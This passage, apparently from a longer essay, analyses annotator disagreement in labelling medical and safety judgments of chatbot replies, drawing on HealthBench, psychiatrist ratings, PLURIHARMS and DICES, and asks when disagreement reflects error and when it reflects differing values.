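When there are no reasons, the pattern of labels across many items might still help. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a method that survey researchers use to separate people's real answers from errors in recording them. They treat an annotator's leaning towards a label as a sum,

μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt,

where μ_j is the true label of item j, β_j is the effect of the item's difficulty, ρ_i is the lasting tendency of annotator i, and σ_ijt is the noise on occasion t, such as tiredness. For tasks with several truths they replace μ_j with μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is the annotator's own stable interpretation of the item.

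Some of these components are easy to separate. Suppose an annotator is asked twice whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and answers "true" the first time and "false" the second. Repeating the question reveals that one answer was a slip. But in another of Chew and colleagues' illustrations, an annotator without medical knowledge twice answers "false" to the true claim that a lack of vitamin D can increase the risk of bone fractures. Because the two answers match, the mistake looks like a firm opinion.

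One test of whether items have a single truth or several uses the second round of VariErr, in which each of the four annotators judged everyone's labels, each of which came with an explanation. A statistical model estimates how much a label's chance of being accepted varies with the item, the person who gave the label, the person judging it, and the pairing of those two people. If most of the variation comes from the items, some items are confusing but people otherwise judge alike, which suggests one shared truth. If more of it comes from people and pairings, annotators may be applying different but consistent interpretations.

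The variances were 1.16 for the judge (about 49% of the four combined), 0.94 for the item (40%), 0.23 for the pairing (10%) and 0.02 for the person who gave the label (1%). Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than one shared truth does.

The figures don't support this very well. In the pattern that Chew and colleagues set out in advance for individual truths, the variances for the label-giver and the pairing should be much larger than the variance for the item, and here they are much smaller. The large variance is between judges, which means that some of the four were stricter than others, and that can happen even when items have a correct answer. The pairing effect is the most interesting result, but some of it might come from people's readiness to approve their own work, since in 4 of the 16 pairings a person judged his or her own labels. The sample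 of people is also tiny. It would be fairer to say that the data fit neither of the two patterns, which is what Chew and colleagues expect of most tasks.

The researchers also give a more basic warning about the method. Annotators may form camps because they share a shortcut or learned from the same examples, or because one camp consists of specialists and the other of novices. The researchers call their result evidence for human label variation, not proof of it.

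An extreme case shows why labels alone cannot provide proof. Ten annotators judge a hundred chatbot replies that each tell a patient a symptom can wait. Five label every reply "safe", and the other five label every reply "unsafe". A positive total means "safe" and a negative total means "unsafe". The example leaves out difficulty and noise.

| Explanation | First bloc | Second bloc |
|---|---|---|
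| The replies are safe, and the second bloc is always wrong | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| The replies are unsafe, and the first bloc is always wrong | −1 + 2 = 1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Each bloc has its own truth, and nobody is wrong | 1 + 0 = 1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

In each sum, the first number is the true value and the second is the bloc's error. All three explanations predict exactly the same thousand labels, so a researcher has to use something other than the data to choose between them. Collecting more labels from the same ten people would not help, because they would repeat their earlier answers. If they reviewed each other's work, each bloc would approve its own labels and reject the rest. A split of nine to one would leave the same problem, though a researcher might be more tempted to side with the nine.

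Statistics can separate stable disagreement from random noise, and noise is a reason to rewrite the instructions or hire more careful annotators. But statistics can't determine whether a group of annotators who consistently disagree with the others have a different perspective or are making the same mistake. To find out, a researcher would need information about the groups or the replies that isn't in the labels, such as what happened to patients who waited.

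### An external check

A researcher can tell the two apart by looking for an external check, meaning something other than the opinions of more annotators that could show a label is wrong. The check is a multiplication for the question about 2,021 and a clinical trial for the one about antibiotics. It is best to choose the check before looking at the votes, because a researcher who has seen them will be tempted to pick one that agrees with the majority.

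Sorting by kind of task also puts the antibiotics item among those with a correct answer, but only an external check shows which answer is correct, regardless of how annotators vote or how sincerely they defend their labels. The check also works well alongside asking annotators for their reasons. If an annotator writes "Colds come from germs and antibiotics kill germs", a researcher can see which claim to look up, and many annotators would withdraw the label once they had seen the answer.

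If an item has a suitable check, it has a correct label, but the lack of a check tells us very little about whether it has one. The question of whether Julius Caesar ate breakfast on the day he died has an answer, though nobody will ever find it. If annotators guessed differently, their disagreement wouldn't make each guess correct. The same is true of many questions about what would have happened if a patient had acted differently. Moral realists would add that a moral question can have a correct answer even if no measurement reveals it. A soft label may be a sensible way to record uncertainty about such items, but it doesn't mean that they have several correct answers.

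A check can also be precise but irrelevant to the question. Chew and colleagues cite work by Jacobs and Wallach on the mismatch between concepts such as "toxicity", "risk" and "merit" and the stand-ins that researchers measure. Anybody could verify how many slurs the joke about a religious group contains, or whether a website took it down, but neither is the same as the joke being offensive. The takedown isn't even an external check, since the website's moderators judge the joke just as annotators do. Somebody has to argue that the check is relevant, and that argument may be as contested as the labels were.

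Some checks also require human interpretation. A biopsy helps to diagnose cancer, but a pathologist has to interpret the slide, and pathologists often disagree. If the patient with the new symptom waits a few days, as advised, and recovers, that doesn't show that the advice was safe, because the patient may have been lucky. A useful check would follow many patients with the same symptom and count how many became seriously ill while they waited.

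Suppose the count is 2 in 1,000. Two annotators could accept this figure and still disagree about the label, because one thinks it is low enough for the advice to be safe and the other doesn't. The criterion gives a clear result for the count, but not for whether it is low enough. Similarly, a chemist can establish whether the instructions in the answer about the poison are correct and which steps are missing, but no experiment determines how much help is too much.

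The criterion therefore works better when applied to questions than to whole items. Annotators could estimate how likely the reply is to lead to serious illness, and separately say how much risk they would accept. A researcher could then correct the estimates against the count and keep the disagreement about acceptable risk. The two questions have to be separated during annotation, because a label of only "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't show which one the annotators disagreed on.

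## Is there a correct answer on medical safety when doctors disagree?

Doctors often disagree about diagnoses, although a diagnosis is a claim about what is wrong with a patient's body. Basile and colleagues therefore expect conflicting labels in medicine, and they cite three low kappas: 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer, 0.29 for detecting ischaemia (a shortage of blood in the heart muscle), and 0.23 for a feature of wave patterns called phase lag. They attribute the 0.29 to EEGs (brain recordings) and the 0.23 to ECGs (heart recordings), but the titles in their reference list show the reverse. The original studies' results are also more encouraging than these three figures suggest.

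### Low kappas in diagnosis

In *Inter-pathologist and pathology report agreement for ovarian tumor characteristics*, Barnard, Pyden and colleagues (2018) had two pathologists independently review slides from 459 ovarian cancers. Barnard and colleagues describe the two pathologists' agreement on tumour type and grade as good overall, and report lower agreement between the pathologists' consensus and the original pathology reports. A kappa of 0.25 is therefore a poor summary of how far the two pathologists agreed on grade.

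The ECG study is more informative. In *Agreement in electrocardiogram interpretation in patients with septic shock*, Mehta, Granton and colleagues (2011) had two physicians read 373 ECGs from 121 critically ill patients. The physicians' agreement was high for some findings, with a kappa of 0.83 for irregular rhythms that start in the heart's upper chambers, but the kappa for ischaemia was only 0.29. They called 15% and 12% of the ECGs ischaemic, and at those rates a kappa of 0.29 means they gave the same verdict on roughly 83% of them. Each physician also read the ECGs twice without any other information about the patient, and the kappas for agreement with their own earlier verdicts on ischaemia were only 0.54 and 0.58. If the physicians had disagreed only because they held different but settled views of what ischaemia looks like, each should have repeated the earlier verdict almost every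 time.

For a third reading, the researchers told the physicians each patient's troponin level, and the kappa for ischaemia rose to 0.52. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and *Cardiac ischemia in patients with septic shock randomized to vasopressin or norepinephrine* (Mehta, Granton and colleagues, 2013) calls it a sensitive and specific marker of dying heart muscle. The higher agreement doesn't prove that the later verdicts were more accurate, because both physicians may just have deferred to the same number. But it suggests they had disagreed partly because they lacked information that a blood test could supply.

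Kappa also depends on the categories researchers offer. In *Interobserver Agreement for Endometrial Cancer Characteristics Evaluated on Biopsy Material*, six pathologists reached a kappa of 0.36 when they graded tumours on a three-step scale and 0.64 on a two-step scale. Most of the disagreement came from the middle grade, where kappa was 0.09. The tumours were the same under both scales, so the lower kappa can't show that there is less of a fact about them. Written criteria may help too. In *Prevalence and Correlates of Ischemic ECG Findings among Adults*, physicians who applied set criteria for ischaemia to ECGs from Tanzania reached a kappa of 0.818. Their patients differed from those with septic shock, though, so the criteria may not be the only reason for the high agreement.

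Researchers can also measure who is right when physicians disagree. *Acute Coronary Syndrome Risk Prediction Using Portable Cable-Free ECG Device* concerns a group of emergencies that includes heart attacks. Physicians who saw only the ECGs had low agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38. The best caught 98% of the real cases and the worst 67%, and the share of unaffected patients they correctly cleared ranged from 40% to 90%. Some of this spread may reflect different views about which mistake is worse, since a physician who is especially worried about missing a heart attack will call more ECGs suspicious, but those views don't change whether a patient had the condition.

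Some disagreement also depends on training. In *Diagnostic Consistency and Morphological Limits of Extraovarian Lesions in Ovarian Serous Tumors*, six pathologists judged whether 33 biopsies showed a metastasis or a less dangerous growth. Specialists in gynaecology agreed with each other and with the consensus at kappas of 0.75 to 0.82, while general pathologists agreed with the consensus at 0.47 to 0.70. This looks like a difference in competence, but it is not conclusive because the consensus was itself based on pathologists' opinions.

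### Doctors grading AI replies

People with medical training also disagree when they judge what a chatbot tells a patient. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, collected 2,800 AI answers to patients' questions about their hospital stays, and three medical students assessed each one. Kappa was 0.35 for whether the answer addressed the question, 0.22 for how it used the patient's notes, and 0.16 for how it used general medical knowledge. Soni and Demner-Fushman find this consistent with "the subjective nature of open-ended clinical text judgments". But whether an answer contradicts the patient's notes is hardly subjective, since anyone who understands both texts can compare them. Also, 83% of the labels for use of the notes were "yes", and this skew lowers kappa.

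The largest set of such judgments belongs to HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. It pairs conversations about health with doctors' criteria for a good reply. One criterion is that the reply contains no factual errors. A language model, GPT-4.1, marks whether each reply meets each criterion. OpenAI had doctors make many of the same yes-or-no decisions to check whether the model grades as doctors would.

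Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The decisions came from 186 doctors and covered 29,511 cases, each of which was one criterion applied to one reply. The doctors split on 22.5% of cases. They answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would split on about 35% of cases, so the kappa is about 0.37.

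To find out where the variation came from, Borgohain and Mariathas modelled each decision as a sum,

y = μ + a + b + e,

where y is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", μ is the overall average, a is the leniency of the doctor, b is how easy the criterion is to meet, and e is whatever remains.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
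| Unexplained | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The tiny share for doctors is good evidence against the idea that some are simply strict and others lenient. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the seven most unusual doctors' votes, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

They interpret the unexplained 81.8% as noise in the doctors' judgments, arising partly from how a particular doctor reacts to a particular case and partly from doctors' inconsistency from one occasion to the next. This overstates the noise, because the model has no term for the quality of an individual reply. If two doctors agree that a reply fails a criterion most replies meet, their verdict also adds to the unexplained part. The paper's other results allow a rough correction. Two doctors split on about 22% of cases, and with yes-or-no labels the average variance within a case is half of that, 0.11. Disagreement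 therefore makes up about 60% of the total variance of 0.18, and differences between cases make up the rest.

Most of the disagreement remains hard to explain. In a separate analysis of which cases the doctors split on, the criterion accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation. No medical specialty differed reliably from any other. A program given the full text of each case did no better than chance at identifying the disputed ones. Doctors agreed more about replies that were clearly good or clearly bad, but this partly follows from the method, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the same doctors' votes.

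In a separate group process, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by whether they contained uncertainty that more information could reduce, caused for example by a missing detail or an ambiguous phrase, or only uncertainty that medicine can't yet resolve.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share on which doctors split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only the kind medicine can't resolve | 2,376 | 13.4% |
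| Some that more information could reduce | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Doctors disagreed no more on conversations about questions medicine has not settled than on conversations without uncertainty. Perhaps they agree that a good reply to an unsettled question admits that it is open. When a detail is missing, however, one doctor may picture a healthy young patient and another a frail old one. Both can then be right about the patient they have in mind, as the contextualist account allows. Adding the patient's age to the conversation might remove the disagreement.

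The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, though, and doctors may have applied different criteria to each group of conversations, which could account for part of the gap. The data are also a weak basis for keeping the labels as perspectives, because exactly two doctors judged 94% of the cases, so nearly every split is one against one and gives a soft label of 0.5. No doctor judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined slides of atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's doctors are similarly inconsistent, some of the recorded splits would disappear or reverse if the same doctors judged the cases again a month later.

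### Three psychiatrists and a suicidal user

The best recent case for treating medical disagreement as a difference in perspective comes from psychiatry. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, eating disorders and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models produced a total of 360 replies. Three certified psychiatrists with shared instructions rated every reply on eight factors covering safety and quality.

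The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In its simplest form this is

ICC = variance between replies / total variance of the ratings.

An ICC of 1 means that differences between the replies explain all the variation in ratings, and an ICC near 0 means that they explain almost none of it. The psychiatrists' ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, below the 0.40 that Jafari and colleagues give as the usual minimum. On one factor, agreement was worse than chance. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm and least about ADHD, although clinical guidance is less prescriptive for ADHD.

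Some psychiatrists were also consistently harsher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, Jafari and colleagues found three coherent outlooks behind the scores, which they call safety-first, engagement-centred and culturally informed. Suppose a user writes that there is no point in going on. A psychiatrist who puts safety first might want the reply to give a crisis line immediately. One who puts engagement first might worry that a user given little more than a phone number will close the chat. A third might first want to know what asking for help would mean in the user's family. An average of their scores would represent none of these views, and Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that preserve the disagreement instead.

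Jafari and colleagues go further and call the disagreement normative and irreducible. The interviews are better evidence that it is normative than that it is irreducible. A clinical outlook can be coherent and still rest on a false prediction. The engagement-centred psychiatrist in the example presumably thinks that keeping the user talking will make suicide less likely, and the safety-first psychiatrist presumably thinks the crisis line will. At least one of them may be wrong. They cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance, so a psychiatrist's confidence and experience are weak evidence that the prediction is right.

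The low ICCs also need careful interpretation, because an ICC falls when the replies are more similar, even if the raters are no further apart than before. If disagreement and differences between replies each contribute a variance of 0.5, the ICC is 0.5, but if the replies contribute only 0.1, it drops to 0.17. Four capable models may well have written rather similar replies. This wouldn't explain a gap of 1.69 points between two psychiatrists. But with only one psychiatrist for each outlook, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the outlook and how much from the person.

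### Why agreement doesn't establish accuracy

Jafari and colleagues want developers to learn from disagreement among experts, but Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, want them to rely less on expert opinion. Kaul and Khurshid propose training medical AI on records of which treatments patients received and what happened to them, and testing it against the results of randomised trials. They complain that developers now use opinions and texts such as practice guidelines as ground truth even where better evidence exists.

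Kaul and Khurshid's main example is the part of HealthBench about factual accuracy. It contains 5,105 replies, and GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged whether each one was free of factual errors. OpenAI concluded from HealthBench's full set of judgments that the model agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other, and Kaul and Khurshid confirm this for the factual part. They then show that the same labels are consistent with very different correct answers. In the table, "yes" means the reply contains no factual errors.

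| GPT-4.1 | Two clinicians | Replies | One possible truth | Another possible truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Both yes | 3,175 | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Split | 1,050 | No | Yes |
| Yes | Both no | 246 | No | Yes |
| No | Both yes | 221 | Yes | No |
| No | Split | 208 | Yes | No |
| No | Both no | 205 | No | No |

The model and both clinicians agree on 3,175 + 205 = 3,380 replies, or 66.2%. If they are right about all of these and the model is wrong about everything else, the model's accuracy is 66.2%. Both clinicians are then right on those 3,380 replies and on the 467 where they jointly oppose the model, and one of them is right on each of the 1,258 where they split. That makes 8,952 correct labels out of 10,210, which Kaul and Khurshid give as 87.6%. If the model is instead right every time, the clinicians' accuracy falls to 78.5%. Agreement counts cannot show which of these cases is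 closer to the truth.

Neither possibility is likely, and Kaul and Khurshid don't claim that either is. Their point is that the labels rule out very little. They could have added that the labels don't guarantee that the 3,380 unanimous verdicts are right. The labels therefore set no useful lower limit on the clinicians' accuracy, but they do set an upper one. If each reply either contains an error or doesn't, one clinician must be wrong in each of the 1,258 splits, so the clinicians can't be right more than about 88% of the time.

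The two clinicians split on 24.6% of these replies, a little more than the 22.5% for HealthBench as a whole. If more disagreement meant more subjectivity, factual accuracy would be more subjective than the average HealthBench criterion. A few splits may concern simplifications where it is unclear whether the statement is wrong or just imprecise. The rest probably occurred because one clinician missed an error or mistook a true statement for one.

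### What expert agreement is worth

It would be a mistake to conclude that doctors' agreement counts for nothing. Suppose two doctors judge independently, and each is right with probability a. They will disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), and a disagreement rate of 24.6% gives a value for a of about 0.86 (or 0.14, if one is prepared to believe that doctors are usually wrong). When two such doctors agree, the chance that they are right is

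a² / (a² + (1 − a)²),

or about 97%. This is a good reason to trust a second opinion, but it depends on the doctors making their mistakes independently.

Doctors often don't disagree. Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of the doctors' criteria on clinical facts and decisions in HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark, came straight from a passage in a guideline or similar document. In their own practice, doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. The comparison is loose because a benchmark criterion isn't a treatment decision, but it suggests that doctors who grade replies tend to look up the same sources, so an error in a source would mislead all of them.

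Kaul and Khurshid give the example of screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer, which randomised trials showed to be less worthwhile than doctors had expected.

Kaul and Khurshid also describe an 87-year-old heart patient with swollen legs. One of her drugs was causing the swelling, and another, which she took to relieve it, was lowering her potassium. OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers doctors' questions from published sources, followed the guidelines and recommended a larger dose of the second drug. Her physician had instead stopped the first drug and reduced the second, and she improved. The case is a fair warning about guidelines, but it is weak evidence about treatment, because it concerns one patient and nobody knows how she would have done on the other plan. Kaul and Khurshid's argument for outcomes is much stronger when it rests on trials than on case reports.

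### What outcomes can settle

Labelling advice by patient outcomes also has problems. Observational records are confounded. Patients whom a chatbot sends to hospital may do worse than those it tells to wait because they were already sicker. Randomisation removes this bias, but no ethics committee would let researchers assign patients to advice they believe to be dangerous. Trials also exclude many kinds of patient and measure average effects, whereas a chatbot's reply is addressed to one person.

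Trials are also slow, and developers would have replaced the chatbot by the time researchers had the result. Trials must be large, too, because serious harm is rare. Suppose 2 in 1,000 patients become seriously ill after one kind of advice and 4 in 1,000 after another. Researchers would need about 12,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling at the usual 5% significance threshold.

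Kaul and Khurshid answer some of these objections. They point out that researchers can correct for known flaws in a trial's design and use data on individual patients to study smaller groups. They would test models on trials that doctors have already run, so nobody would have to wait for new ones, and they expect the shift away from opinion to take years. This seems reasonable for treatments, but it helps less with a chatbot's wording. Few trials compare different ways of telling a patient to wait, and a safe reply requires more than a good forecast of what a drug does. For most such replies, doctors' opinions will remain the best evidence, and a split among them is a good reason for a model to be uncertain.

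Even a perfect trial needs an endpoint, the result that researchers decide in advance to count. Trials once relied heavily on surrogate endpoints, such as the level of a substance in the blood, which can improve while the patient does not. Deaths and heart attacks are better endpoints, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh a prevented death against a hundred unnecessary biopsies. The choice is harder in mental health, because many outcomes are reports of how a patient feels and may take years to emerge.

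Suppose researchers compared two ways of answering suicidal users. Replies that immediately urge the user to call a crisis line lead to 3 hospital admissions for self-harm per 1,000 users over the following year. Replies that first explore what is wrong lead to 4, but more of those users are in therapy by the end of the year. Any psychiatrist who had expected the exploratory replies to prevent more admissions would have been wrong, and a dataset that kept that forecast as a perspective would be keeping a mistake. But the result wouldn't settle whether the extra therapy justifies the extra admission, or how far a chatbot should direct somebody who has asked only to be heard. Kaul and Khurshid accept limits of this kind, since they leave empathy, social norms and ethics to people's judgment.

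## Are judgments of harm subjective?

Only partly. A trial could tell the psychiatrists which reply leads to fewer hospital admissions, but not how much extra therapy would justify one more admission. Most judgments of harm mix questions of both sorts. An annotator who labels a chatbot's reply "harmful" may be answering any of these, or several at once:

- What would the reply cause, or enable somebody to do?
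- How likely is that, and how severe would it be?
- Who would bear the harm?
- Is the risk acceptable?
- Does a written policy forbid the reply?

Researchers can check what a reply causes by studying outcomes, and how likely an outcome is by counting cases. Severity is harder to check. A hospital can record how long an injury took to heal, but no record shows whether a broken wrist is worse than a month of humiliation. Who bears the harm is usually a matter of fact, though it may take some investigation. Researchers can settle what a policy forbids by reading its text or, if the text is unclear, by asking its writers for a ruling, so they don't need to count annotators' votes. Acceptability has no external check, although moral realists would say it may still have a correct answer.

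### A joke and a question about self-harm

Suppose this time that the joke about a religious group is plainly insulting. For comparison, suppose that a user asks which objects the academic literature most often mentions in connection with self-harm, and the chatbot answers with a list from published studies. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) gives this question as an example that divided its annotators.

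| Question | Insulting joke | List in reply to the self-harm question | External check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would it cause or enable? | Hurt feelings, perhaps more contempt for the group | Knowledge that a user at risk might act on, or help with a nurse's essay | Studies of outcomes, including surveys of people who heard the joke |
| How likely and how severe? | How many believers it hurts, and how badly | How many of the people who ask are at risk, and whether the list changes what they do | Yes for likelihood, partly for severity |
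| Who bears it? | Believers, who may not have asked to hear it | Mainly the user, then the user's family | Finding out who is affected |
| Is it acceptable? | Whether the amusement is worth the hurt | Whether to refuse everyone in order to protect a few | None |
| Does a policy forbid it? | Whether the joke "demeans" a religion | Whether a list counts as "instructions" | The text and its authors' ruling |

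Checking the joke's effects by asking believers is different from hiring more annotators. A believer who says that the joke hurt her is reporting one of its effects and is unlikely to be wrong, while an annotator who says that believers will laugh it off is making a prediction, which can be wrong. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI-generated images, separates harm to the annotator from harm to other people. Two annotators who disagree about whether an image upsets them can both be right, but if they disagree about whether it would upset refugees, a researcher could check who is right by asking some refugees.

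Annotators who had a survey of believers could still disagree about whether a chatbot should tell the joke to a user who asked for it. The case for keeping both labels is strongest for this disagreement.

With the self-harm list, much more depends on facts that nobody has. An annotator who pictures a student asking will label it differently from one who pictures a teenager in distress, and neither knows how often each kind of user asks. This may be partly why the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm.

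A simple model shows how hard it is to tell from the labels what people disagree about. Suppose an annotator calls the list unsafe when

p × s > t,

where p is the chance that the list contributes to an injury, s is the severity of the injury, and t is the most expected harm that the annotator will accept. If everyone agrees on the severity, s can be set to 1.

| Annotator | Estimate of p | Highest acceptable risk | Label |
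|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Unsafe |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Safe |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Unsafe |
| D | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Safe |

A and B disagree about a fact, and good data on p would bring them to the same label. C and D already agree on the facts, so more data wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Both pairs produce a soft label of 0.5.

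### Judging facts and judging rules

One remedy is to ask annotators only about the facts and compute the verdict with a formula. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this in the experiment that Fleisig and colleagues describe. The experiment used four invented rules: the dress code, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule and asked two separate groups of 20 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, about each item.

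One group saw the item and said whether each of the three features was present. They did not see the rule, and the researchers counted a violation whenever somebody ticked at least one feature. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the first group's labels "descriptive", but not in the sense of descriptive guidelines, since those guidelines and prescriptive ones would both count as descriptive for them.)

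The people who judged the rule itself found fewer violations. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. It was significant for 63% of the meals on which at least 20% of the first group disagreed with the majority.

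Vagueness alone can't explain the gap, although the features were often vague, since nobody had said how big a large dog is. If people only had different ideas of "large", about the same share should call a dog large as say that it breaks a rule against large dogs. Balagopalan and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. The gap remained when they told the first group what the judgment was for, such as clothes for an office or school. In smaller checks, it made no significant difference whether people judged the rule before or after the features, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

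Some of the gap could still come from how the researchers constructed the violations, because answering three questions gives people three chances to tick a box by mistake. If the chance is 5% each time, a harmless item gets at least one wrong tick 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of the time, against 5% for a single question about the rule. The first group ticked 11 of the 12 features more often than the second group did, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since people who had just said that an item broke no rule had little reason to tick anything.

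Balagopalan and colleagues' explanation, like Fleisig and colleagues', is that people are more cautious when a verdict could hurt someone, and a little decision theory makes the idea precise. Let q be an annotator's confidence that the item has the prohibited feature, w the cost of wrongly finding a violation, and m the cost of missing a real one. A "yes" has an expected cost of (1 − q)w and a "no" has an expected cost of qm, so "yes" is the better answer when

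q > w / (w + m).

The threshold is a half when both mistakes are equally bad, and two thirds when a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation. An annotator who is 60% sure that a skirt counts as short would then tick "short" but not say that it breaks the dress code. She would be judging the same skirt both times, without contradicting herself.

On this account, annotators who seem to be applying a written policy are also deciding what is acceptable. The leniency may not carry over to chatbots, because flagging a chatbot's reply accuses nobody, while missing a dangerous one may lead to injury. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging falls to a 0.1 probability of harm, so annotators should flag even some replies they think are probably fine.

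The difference also affected models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained some models on each kind of label and tested them all against people's judgments of whether the rule had been broken. Models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and found too many violations in all four settings. On average, they lost as much accuracy as if the researchers had corrupted 20% to 40% of the training labels or thrown away 50% to 95% of the data.

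"Accurate" here means agreeing with people who had read the rule. A school that wrote its dress code carefully might reply that those people were too lenient and that the stricter models were right. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first or to begin with a verdict, but they conclude that normative judgment can't be neatly divided into facts and rules. The experiment gives good support for this as a claim about how people reach verdicts. It doesn't follow that factual questions have no correct answers, or that a researcher can't correct an annotator who gets them wrong. But researchers can't safely ask about the facts alone and assume they know what the annotator would have said about the harm.

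### Does tangible harm bring agreement?

Li and colleagues provide the most detailed recent data on whether people disagree more about insults than about injuries. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. They chose 150 of the 62,612 results, mostly from the middle of the range. One hundred people in the United States then rated each of the 150 from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, which gave 15,000 ratings.

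Li and colleagues used other models to describe the harmful actions, effects and values involved in each prompt. Ratings were higher for prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime. They were lower for prompts involving psychological or social harm when the other features were held constant. Annotators therefore seem to give more weight to immediate physical danger than to diffuse or emotional harm.

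That finding concerns how high the ratings were, not how far people agreed. Li and colleagues report that ratings were most spread out for prompts written to be moderately to fairly harmful (levels 0.4 to 0.8 on their scale). The evidence that people agree again once the danger is obvious is weak, because only about 3% of the prompts, four or five in all, came from the top two levels by design.

Part of the pattern also follows from the limits of the scale. If ratings between 0 and 100 have an average of m, their variance can't exceed m(100 − m). The standard deviation can therefore reach 50 when the average is 50, but only 30 when it is 90. A better test would compare prompts with similar average ratings to see whether ratings varied less for those about physical injury.

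The self-harm question suggests that the answer may be no. Self-harm is about as tangible as harm gets, and hardly anyone thinks it is fine. People could still disagree about what a reply would do, especially as Li and colleagues showed annotators only the prompts, leaving them to imagine who was asking and what the chatbot would say. Harm to children is tangible too, and Li and colleagues found that annotators' ethnicity, sexual orientation and political affiliation slightly affected how much weight they gave it. They conclude that disagreement comes partly from the interaction between who the annotators are and which harms a prompt describes.

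Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed traits to interact. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. If harmfulness were purely subjective, we would expect traits to explain more of the variation. But the comparison slightly favors prompt features, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from harmless to criminal.

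Annotators also differed in ways that their traits didn't explain. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts, it predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of about 20 points, compared with about 25 points when they showed it everyone's average ratings instead. So the differences between people are partly stable. But that doesn't show that they are differences in values, because somebody who consistently gives high ratings may care more about harm, overestimate how often it happens, or just like the right-hand side of the scale. The instructions were to place each prompt between two examples according to one's own values and judgment, which didn't rule out any of these explanations.

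### Three sources of disagreement

Researchers have used an older dataset, DICES, to look for the reasons behind such differences. Lora Aroyo, who co-wrote "Truth Is a Lie", and her colleagues published it in 2023, when most safety datasets still reduced several annotators' answers to one label. One part contains 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot, and 123 people judged the safety of every one. Each conversation also has a gold label from safety experts.

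Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used these labels to work out the rules that each annotator seemed to follow. They started with a list of simple concepts, such as "user: asks for advice", and had a language model mark which ones appeared in each conversation. Then they fitted a separate small model to each annotator's labels. This model classifies a conversation as safe unless it contains certain combinations of concepts. Under a typical rule, a conversation is unsafe if somebody presents a false claim as true, the chatbot is kind, and the chatbot changes the subject. Because every annotator's rules use the same concepts, a researcher can list the rules that one person follows and another doesn't.

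Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They told one AI annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules reflected the difference. With ordinary AI annotators, the small models reproduced 71% to 83% of the labels on new items. On DICES, they compared each person's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels, and compared groups of annotators with one another. They attribute the disagreement to three sources.

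| Source | Example in DICES | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Operational failure | Some people called a conversation unsafe because of the user's message, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply | Better training and quality control |
| Policy ambiguity | Some people thought it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject without correcting the user, or to ask a follow-up question about something harmful | A clearer policy |
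| Value pluralism | Age groups differed over a gentle reply to a user who thought the Earth was flat | Deliberation about whose views to include |

An operational failure is the easiest of these to establish because the instructions specified what to judge. But with only 350 labels per person, a rule may be based on a few conversations, and an annotator who seems to misread the task may have objected to the reply for another reason.

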